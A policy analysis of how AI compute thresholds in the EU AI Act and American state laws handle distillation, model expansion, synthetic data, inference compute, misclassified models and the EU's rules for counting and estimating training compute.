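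Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either adjusting the student model's total for the compute saved or, more simply, applying the extra duties to any student whose teacher was above the threshold. With the second option, the regulator would not have to estimate the compute saved, but it would have to know which model was the teacher.

A defender of compute thresholds could reply that distillation leaves little gap in practice. Companies distill models mainly to save money, since small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Producing a good model this way also requires a strong model to distill from, just as reasoning training works only on a strong pre-trained model. If that stronger model crossed the threshold, its developer is already subject to the rules and known to the regulator.

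### When the teacher belongs to another company

This reply is much weaker when one company trains its student on another company's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to train their own models. Anthropic accepted that distillation is a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use on their own models, but complained that these companies had broken its terms of service and regional access restrictions.

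Later in the year, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of secretly using Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to each. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million between May and July to Alibaba, which it said had used them to fine-tune its Qwen models, and more than 23 million in the same months to Moonshot. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a similar campaign and linked a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot.

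By a rough calculation, this would add little to a student's training compute. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, or about 3 × 10^11 tokens in total, and the student had 100 billion parameters. Training the student once on all these tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11, or about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than 2 percent of the EU's threshold. The token and parameter counts are invented, but training a student ten times larger would still take less than a fifth of the threshold.

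The public evidence for the accusations is thin. The accusers are competitors of the accused companies, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published the server logs, account records or training data that could establish the claims. The article covers another report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's newest model. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the architecture.

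*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-linked Global Times, quotes the Chinese expert Tian Feng. He calls distillation a widely used compression technique and Anthropic's accusations an attempt to hold China back. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, one of the seven laboratories that Anthropic later named.

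There is better evidence that Chinese developers distil American models in general. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that the practice had spread from research into ordinary industrial use, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The article notes that distillation is not illegal. US officials have warned that some of it may amount to intellectual-property theft, while Chinese officials defend the technique and say they are open to acting where theft occurs.

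If the accusations are even partly true, a teacher model crossing a threshold offers little protection, because the resulting duties fall on its developer and do not extend to a student that another company trains and releases. Anthropic argues that such students are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. It says that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, distilled cybersecurity skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that a US government centre later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-parameter model for cyber operations released until then. This judgement does not show how much of the skill came from distillation, but it is a reason to doubt that distillation transfers only harmless abilities.

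The rule that a student model inherits its teacher's status would be difficult to enforce against a developer that had used the teacher in breach of contract, because the developer would have to disclose the breach to the regulator. The same developer might not have broken any law on compute thresholds, since it could accurately report its own training compute and still fall below the threshold.

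But the owner of the teacher model can restrict access to it, which may work better than any counting rule. In The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic reports that new measures cut the data taken from its models by 90 to 99 percent. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the company expects the contest with distillers to continue. It also says that distillers spread their requests across several providers, so one provider's defences may send them to another.

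One person familiar with Z.ai's plans said that improved safeguards against distillation had partly delayed the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The other part of the reply, that a good student needs a strong base model, is better supported. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, says that limits on distillation mostly affect post-training and the updates between major releases, while limits on computing power affect the large pre-training runs that flagship models need. According to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, a complete loss of overseas computing could stretch the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than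 a year. A company in that position still depends on large training runs, which a compute threshold can cover. There is also no sign in the disputes that any of these developers distilled models to stay below a threshold. Their more obvious motives were cost and a shortage of advanced chips.

### Model expansion

A developer can also enlarge a model it has already trained by copying the model's parameters into part of a bigger one, filling the rest with new parameters and continuing training. Because the bigger model starts with some of what the smaller one learned, it reaches a given level of performance sooner than a model of the same size trained from scratch.

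Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20 and 76 percent of the training compute, depending on the method. The range comes from a collection of separate experiments, including these:

| Model | Type | Compute saved compared with training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Language | 22.5% |
| BERT-Base | Language | 39.2% with one method, 44.7% with another |
| GPT-Base | Language | 59.9% |
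| DeiT-B | Images | 76.4% |

The highest figure is for an image model. For language models, the saving was at most about 60 percent, a 2.5-fold reduction. All the models in the table are tiny by current standards (BERT-Base has about 110 million parameters), so the savings may not be the same for a model near 10^25 FLOP.

Better record-keeping would not close this gap, because enlarging a small model does reduce the compute used. Under the EU's cumulative count, the training of both the small model and the enlarged one probably belongs in the total, but the small model adds little, only about 1 percent in one comparison. With a 60 percent saving, a model that would have needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch needs 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Neither model has to cross the threshold at any stage, so the argument that the strong base model is already regulated does not apply.

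The saving is limited, so a developer could use it to get under the EU's threshold only if the model would otherwise have needed between 1 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a separate threshold of 5 × 10^24 for enlarged models, or 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest saving. The lower threshold is hard to justify for language models because the evidence for it comes from an image model.

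### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on material that other models have written. In the simplest method, they have a strong model write explanations or worked solutions and train the new model on the best of them. This overlaps with distillation, but the new model learns from the finished text rather than from the strong model's output probabilities. Developers also use models to judge human writing, discard weak documents and fill in missing steps in mathematical arguments. For Kimi K2, Moonshot had models generate practice environments with tools, tasks and marking criteria.

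Generating synthetic training data can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates it at about 25 percent of the pre-training budget for phi-4, a small Microsoft model trained partly on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, though it notes that phi-4 used an unusually high share of such data. President Biden's executive order did not count this compute. The EU's total does, but it leaves out the compute used to train GPT-4o to write well.

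The benefit of synthetic data is harder to estimate than the compute used to generate it. Pistillo and Villalobos do not give a figure for it, and the phi-4 percentage does not show how much ordinary training the data replaced. The benefit must depend on how good the generating model is and how well the developer can check its output. Proofs and computer programs are promising because a developer can test them and keep only the correct ones.

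Ord treats synthetic data as a use of inference compute "during training", where it can make a model permanently better, rather than "at deployment", where it gives customers better answers. Reports suggest that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1.

Ord thinks the consequences for regulators are small if companies use this data only as extra text for pre-training. The shortage of good text would ease, pre-training would grow again, and compute thresholds would work much as before. He is more concerned about a repeated cycle in which a developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new version to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and then lets the new version reason at length.

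AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, learned in this way. Its network guided a search through possible moves, and the developers then trained the network to predict what the search had chosen. After 40 days, the network played at a professional level without search, and far better than any human player with it. Ord says it is not at all clear that the cycle would work for language models. The improvement might stop after a few rounds or occur only in fields where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics.

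Ord expects inference during training to count towards the EU AI Act's compute total and to push such a model over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But on his reading, the threshold triggers oversight only once a company places the model on the EU market, so it could make its best internal model much more capable before anyone outside the company knew.

### Inference compute at deployment

A trained model can often do better if it uses more computation to answer each question (inference compute). It can write a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and have a program pick the best. None of this adds to training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed the EU's threshold, the revoked US threshold and the UK's emerging approach, and found that none imposed any duty based on inference compute.

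To estimate how much training this can replace, Pistillo and Villalobos first need a normal level of inference. By a common rule of thumb, a developer gets the most from a given amount of training compute by using about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters then takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations, and producing one token takes about 2N. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have about 90 billion parameters and use roughly 10^11 FLOP per token. Inference compute per token therefore grows only with the square root of training compute, so a model trained with a hundred times more compute uses about ten times more per token.

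They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can usually substitute for about a 100-fold increase in training compute. Beyond that, performance on most tasks stops improving. Mathematics and programming are exceptions, where 100,000 to a million times more inference can substitute for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training. These ratios come from a 2023 analysis that Villalobos co-wrote for Epoch. In Ruiloba Portilla's more recent comparison, about 14 times more inference made up for ten times less training, which roughly agrees with the general ratio.

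Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators convert the extra inference compute into training compute and add it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10^15 FLOP on a request instead of 10^11. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but it is four, and the figure should be 10^14 for an increase of three. Three orders of magnitude of inference would replace about two of training, so the regulator would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP.

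Ord gives a more extreme example, in which 10,000 times more inference compute makes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform as well as one trained with 10^27. That is optimistic for most tasks, given the limits that Pistillo and Villalobos describe. Ord accepts that performance often plateaus, but points out that companies are finding ways to get further gains. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

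Cost discourages developers, especially those with millions of customers, from relying on inference alone to avoid a threshold. A developer pays for training once but pays for extra inference every time someone asks a question. If each answer takes 100 times more compute, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many requests.

A high cost per question is less of an obstacle to someone who wants only a few very good answers. Ord gives the example of a person seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, who might spend a great deal on a handful of questions. With that much spending per question, more models could reach a dangerous level of performance, including some well below today's thresholds.

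Ord notes that the EU's code of practice requires developers of systemic-risk models to consider inference compute. This affects how they assess those models but does not bring any others into the systemic-risk tier. Ord suggests that a second threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, could apply to models trained to reason at length, but concedes that this would make the rules more complicated and the cutoff less clear.

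The conversion proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos would be even harder to apply. They acknowledge that extra inference could make hundreds of smaller models relevant in mathematics and programming, too many for a regulator to watch easily. The amount of inference also varies between requests, and the customer often chooses it, so a developer could not give a single figure for the model before releasing it.

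## Where a fixed threshold picks out the wrong models

A compute threshold can misclassify models even when nobody is trying to evade it. A narrow tool may take more compute to train than a chatbot, and an efficient developer may build a leading model with a fraction of the compute its rivals use. These mistakes become more common the longer a threshold stays unchanged.

### Narrow and ordinary models above the line

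The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include several examples of models that the 10^23 FLOP test misclassifies. One is a speech-transcription model, like the one Freshfields describes, that was trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. The Commission excludes it as too narrow to be general-purpose. For the same reason, it excludes a model that reads text aloud, one that composes songs with lyrics, and one that makes sound effects and can produce some incoherent speech.

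In two other examples, the Commission applies the test more loosely than its wording allows. The test covers only models that generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission counts a model that sharpens images and another that fills in damaged parts of images as meeting the test, because both can generate images. This does not affect the result, because the Commission excludes both models as too narrow anyway.

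Models that play chess or simulate the weather do not meet the test at any amount of compute, because they produce the wrong kind of output. All of the Commission's worked exceptions take models out of the tier. It gives no example of a general-purpose model below 10^23, which the threshold would wrongly exclude.

The figure of 10^23 FLOP comes from a recital suggesting that general-purpose models have at least a billion parameters. The Commission chose it as the compute typically used to train a model of that size on a large amount of data. By the formula 6 × N × D, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Under the older rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, training the same model would take about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 800 times less. The figure therefore depends on how developers were training small models in 2025.

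Mistakes matter more at the 10^25 threshold, where the duties are heavier. As of about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models probably trained with at least that much compute. One is Inflection-2, which Epoch counts among the lower-performing models at this scale. Three others are video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, although Epoch calls its judgement on them speculative.

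If the estimates are right, the AI Act presumes that any of these general-purpose models on the EU market matches the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The extra duties address chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A video generator could plausibly contribute to manipulation, but it seems unlikely to help anyone hack a power grid.

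### Capable models below the line

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a clear example of a capable model that the EU's threshold misses. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Only the parameters in use count in the formula. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

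6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training R1-Zero's base model took a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold, as estimated from the developer's own figures. The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero added about a fifth more, for a total of roughly 4 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

DeepSeek reported benchmark scores close to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. These estimates are rough because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published enough information for a direct calculation, so Epoch inferred the compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

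One of those trials involved Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Epoch would have guessed 1.5 × 10^25 from its scores, so a regulator with only the test results would have put the model above the threshold when its training compute was actually below it. The difference is within the method's usual error, which makes this case weaker evidence than DeepSeek-V3.

California's threshold of 10^26 probably missed GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes GPT-5 as the new state of the art. It gives no FLOP figure for the model but says GPT-4.5 very likely used more. Epoch's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, so if both are right, GPT-5 was below the threshold. But Epoch rates the GPT-4.5 figure as low-precision, and if the true figure were 60 percent higher, the comparison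 would no longer show whether GPT-5 was below the threshold.

Epoch roughly estimates that with $2 million of reasoning post-training, OpenAI could match GPT-4.5's overall performance after $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million. Epoch thinks OpenAI kept the model small because it was under pressure from competitors, and because scaling up post-training on a larger model would have taken more time and experiments.

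GPT-5 was probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53. Lawmakers could hardly have predicted this from earlier releases. Each full generation of GPT had used about a hundred times more compute than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. The 2024 essay defending compute thresholds had proposed a line between GPT-4's compute and the amount expected for GPT-5, which is where California's threshold falls. OpenAI did not avoid any duties as a result, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.

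The EU's upper tier covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes a specialised biological model, such as one that only designs proteins, however much compute was used to train it. The Commission could not designate such a model either. Biological models are also relatively small. Epoch AI searched for ones above 10^25 FLOP and found none that had been publicly disclosed. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models, but President Trump revoked the order.

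### How a fixed number ages

Researchers disagree about how fast better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Three estimates of the yearly reduction are about threefold, about sixfold, and between 16- and 60-fold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log g years. The table applies this formula to the EU's threshold.

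| Yearly efficiency gain | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed to match a two-year-old model trained with 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The last row is hard to believe. A model with a billion parameters reaches 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP after training on fewer than 500 billion tokens, and it would have to match a frontier model from two years earlier. A 60-fold rate might hold for a short period of catching up, perhaps with help from distillation, but it is unlikely to last for years across all abilities.

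Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with two older models shows why the estimates can differ so much. It used about 6.4 times less compute than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. That is a 2.9-fold reduction a year, and it probably understates the gain because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model. Compared with GPT-4o, which was only seven months older, it used about 11.5 times less, a 66-fold reduction a year. Much of the 66-fold figure may come from error in the GPT-4o estimate, or from OpenAI having trained GPT-4o less efficiently than it could have. Even at a threefold reduction a year, a threshold written in 2024 to track a fixed level of capability needed revising by 2026.

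Growing budgets, by contrast, push ordinary models over the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a finding that the compute used to train frontier systems doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, and companies behind the frontier follow. The same thing happened earlier at 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI found only two models above that level in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023 alone.

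The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described systemic-risk models as the work of "a handful of companies" and put the cost of training one at tens of millions of euros. By about mid-2025, the 33 models on Epoch's list came from twelve developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch estimates that Aramco's Metabrain took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than three times as much as DeepSeek-V3.

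Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for serving customers, so training runs may not have grown in proportion to spending.

The number of covered models is uncertain even for the recent past. Besides the 33, Epoch AI listed 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 but could not rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above that line by the end of 2028. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counts only notable models, and warns that such projections increasingly undercount the total as the frontier moves past a threshold.

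No single threshold can correct both errors. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The higher threshold would remove Metabrain and Inflection-2, but by Epoch's estimates it would also remove GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and probably GPT-5. Of the 25 models on the mid-2025 list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain, and Epoch calls the figure for Opus 4 speculative. Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 would bring in DeepSeek-V3, but also many models that nobody regards as frontier models.

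### Ways to correct the result

A provider that contests the presumption of systemic risk bears the burden of proof. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, data and training methods. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A provider cannot succeed by pointing to its safety measures, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. A provider therefore cannot rely on one of Hooker's examples of misclassification, in which a model with safety training has the same operation count as one without it.

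Over time, it should become easier for a provider to show that a model above the threshold is not one of "the most advanced models", because the Commission does not read that phrase in the Act as a fixed level of capability. A new model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have been hard to distinguish from the frontier in 2023, but in 2026 its provider could point to many stronger models. The Commission will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. A company might still hesitate to argue formally that its new product is not among the best.

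This procedure is less useful for older models because of its timing. The provider presents its arguments with the notification, and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. If the Commission has designated a model, its provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that. The guidelines do not describe an equivalent right for a provider whose model entered the tier through the compute threshold and is no longer among the most advanced.

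Providers submit these arguments to the Commission, which must respect their business secrets, and it is unclear whether any provider has won an exemption.

The European Commission can bring in a general-purpose model like DeepSeek-V3 by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In answers to questions about AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The extra duties begin when the provider learns of the decision, so they do not cover the period in which the threshold missed the model.

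No credible report of a designation had appeared by December 2026. The Commission's enforcement powers had begun only four months earlier, by which time the panel of 60 experts had held its first meeting. According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, with one group covering safety and security and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covering copyright and training-data summaries. These requests concern how providers comply with their duties, and the article mentions none about whether a model below 10^25 belongs in the upper tier.

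The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the Council can block. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces the recital in which the drafters called 10^25 an "initial threshold" and wrote that it should change with algorithms and hardware. But the Act has no formula or schedule for changing it, as Ansari points out. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text, two years after the Act entered into force, and in October 2026 the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* described the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

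California sets a schedule for review but gives its regulator less power. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess each year whether the legal definitions need updating. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass. The first recommendations were due by 1 January 2027, so the annual review was still untested in December 2026.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

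A relative threshold would adjust to growth in training compute without repeated new decisions. For research purposes, Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was in the top five by training compute when it was released. A law could use the same rule, or cover any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. Either rule would keep the number of covered models small as compute grows.

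The largest model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list was Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the second rule would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25. Six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate are above it: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is below the threshold, although Epoch considers it state of the art. Epoch found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller ones.

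A relative threshold based on compute therefore covers fewer ordinary models but misses more of the efficient ones. It also makes every developer's duties depend on the largest training run, so one company with a very large and inefficient model could raise the threshold enough to exempt its competitors.

The uncertainty for developers, also a drawback of Hooker's proposal, is easier to fix. A regulator could announce each year's threshold in advance, based on the largest training run reported the previous year. The Commission already collects the information it would need, since providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must report their compute to two significant figures.

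A company loses its lead when competitors train larger models, but a model that could help someone make a weapon can still do so. Letting such a model drop out of the rules makes sense only if society has meanwhile become better at defending itself. The European Commission gives "potential societal adaptation" as one reason the set of systemic-risk models may change, but neither rule based on relative compute measures whether that adaptation has happened.

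## What counts as training compute and how it is measured

A compute threshold needs a rule about which operations to count. Article 51 of the AI Act refers only to the cumulative computation used for a model's training. Recital 111 adds that this includes work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The detailed rules are in an annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Because of these rules, two equally capable models can fall on different sides of the threshold.

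### The EU's counting rules

The European Commission counts training compute in two ways. For the 10^23 FLOP test of whether a model is general-purpose, a provider counts only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train a small model and another 8 × 10^22 to generate training data for it. The sum is 1.4 × 10^23, but the model stays below 10^23 in the first test because generating data does not count there.

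The Commission considers a complete list impossible because training methods change too quickly, so it gives a general rule and some examples. The table shows how they apply to the 10^25 threshold.

| Use of computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
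| Training of existing parameters that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something, including failed attempts to generate data | No |
| Tests that only diagnose the model | No |
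| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10. Otherwise, it could generate a huge amount of text, train on a small, excellent selection, and count almost none of the compute used to generate the text.

The rule on merged models is less clear. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with another 1 × 10^24 each, and averages their parameters into one model. If the developer counts the shared base once, the total is 9 × 10^24. If it counts the base separately for each version, the total is 1.6 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Counting the base once seems more natural, since the developer performed those operations only once, but the Commission does not address the case.

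Training after release can also matter. The European Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, and it tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute for as long as the model exists. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore cross the threshold if its provider later added 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The provider could object that Recital 111 mentions only work done before deployment. (A separate test, based on one-third of the original model's compute, applies when another company modifies the model.)

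The Commission does not seem to have amended the guidelines in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives their dates as April and July 2026, but these dates are probably wrong. It describes the same 10^23 threshold, and the European Commission's own page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025 and still listed only that version in May 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also places their publication soon after 10 July 2025.

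### Estimating the total

A provider can estimate its training compute from the hardware it used:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, and U is the share of that peak they achieved on average. Suppose a company runs 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 35 days, or about 3.02 million seconds. The European Commission gives the H100 a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, the total is:

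5,000 × (3.02 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Utilisation is the hardest of the four to know in advance, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its examples, which would put the same run at 7.5 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

Developers can instead calculate the operations from the model's design, usually as 6 operations per parameter per token. Repeated data counts every time the model processes it. The Commission gives the example of an unnamed model with 2.6 billion parameters, whose developer trained it on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. The Commission therefore counts about 10 trillion tokens and arrives at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

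The Commission recommends the formula for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. It calls such a model large if it has many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens it can read at once. For a model that reads a million tokens, one-twelfth is about 83,000, so practically every language model qualifies. The Commission cites the 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues for the formula, but that paper applies the one-twelfth condition to the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than its number of parameters. When the text is long compared with that width, relating each token to all the earlier ones takes significant computation that the formula leaves out. A provider that trains heavily on very long texts could therefore follow the Commission's wording and still undercount its training compute.

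Providers must count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. They can store numbers in 16 bits or round them to 8, and chips calculate faster with the shorter format. Rounding makes training cheaper but does not reduce the count, so it cannot bring a model under the threshold. A provider using the hardware formula must enter the chip's peak speed for the format it trained in. If it entered the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run on a chip that is twice as fast at 8 bits, and left the utilisation unchanged, it would record half the true total.

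### A student and its teacher

The rules on synthetic data and distillation can decide the result for an otherwise ordinary model. Suppose a company trains a student model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 60 percent of the EU's threshold. One trillion of the tokens are synthetic. The company generated 10 trillion tokens with a teacher model of 400 billion parameters and kept a tenth of them.

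The Commission gives no formula for generating text. A model that only writes does not learn from its errors, so it needs about two operations per parameter for each token instead of six:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

The company has to add the compute used to generate all of the teacher's text to the compute used to train the student, which brings the total to 1.4 × 10^25, above the threshold. If it had to count only the compute for the text it kept, the teacher's share would be 8 × 10^23 and the total would be 6.8 × 10^24.

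It can be hard to tell discarded samples, which count, from failed experiments, which do not. Suppose the teacher generated the text in ten batches and the company used only one. The company could describe the other nine as failed experiments, which would keep the student below the threshold, while a regulator could call them rejected samples, which would put the student above it. The European Commission exempts experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them, so the answer depends on whether the company needed the nine batches to select the tenth. The records of a real project might support either answer.

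Publishing the synthetic data would reduce the total to 6 × 10^24, even though the student would be the same. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. This reason makes sense for text that a developer collected from the internet, but a company that generated the data itself knows the data is synthetic and roughly how much computation it took.

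A court might also reject the exemption, because Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation without an exception for public data, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission does not say when a company must publish the data, or whether it must include the text it discarded. Publishing a trillion tokens of a teacher model's best output would also give competitors free training data. That would deter a company that keeps its models secret more than one that already gives them away.

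The student's total never includes the compute used to train the teacher. Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times as much as training the student. If the company offers the teacher in the EU, the teacher is itself presumed to be a systemic-risk model. If the company uses the teacher only internally, the student's total may be the only one it has to assess.

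The rules are less clear if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text. The teacher then processes the training text but does not write any. Running it over all 10 trillion tokens would again take about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission exempts the compute used to train a teacher but does not mention compute used to run one in this way. Its general rule is that everything contributing to the model's capabilities counts, which suggests that the company should include this compute.

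### What the 30 percent margin permits

The European Commission lets providers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. If a provider reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total can be as high as 1.3 × 10^25. Conversely, a provider whose model used 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP could estimate slightly more than 10^25 and notify the Commission unnecessarily.

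Between about 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, two honest providers with identical models could reach opposite conclusions about whether they are over the threshold. Two models discussed in the previous section are in this range: Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24, and Aramco's Metabrain, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25. The student in the example is outside the range because its true total is 1.4 × 10^25, so the lowest estimate within the margin is about 1.1 × 10^25, still over the threshold.

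A provider that knows its total is 1.2 × 10^25 cannot use the margin to report 9.3 × 10^24 as its best judgement. But providers often have to choose between reasonable assumptions, and the margin is wide enough to cover many of them. For instance, if a provider assumes 50 percent utilisation, its estimate is within the margin as long as the true utilisation is between 35 and 65 percent.

A wide margin makes sense before training, when the Commission expects the first estimate and the company has only a plan. It is harder to justify after training, when the company should have records of how long its chips ran and how many tokens it processed, so the Commission could set a narrower margin for finished models. The Commission also asks for the total to two significant figures, which suggests more precision than the margin guarantees. If a company reports 2.3 × 10^25, the actual figure could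 be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25.

Only the guidelines include the margin; the Act's threshold does not. A court could therefore decide that a model was above 10^25 even though its provider's estimate was below it and acceptable under the guidelines. The Commission would probably not fine that provider, since it has said it will base enforcement on its own interpretation.

### How American laws count

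American lawmakers have said much less about how to count training compute. Illinois joined California and New York in using the 10^26 threshold when Governor Pritzker signed a law in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The three states' laws differ in what they count and how they treat distilled models.

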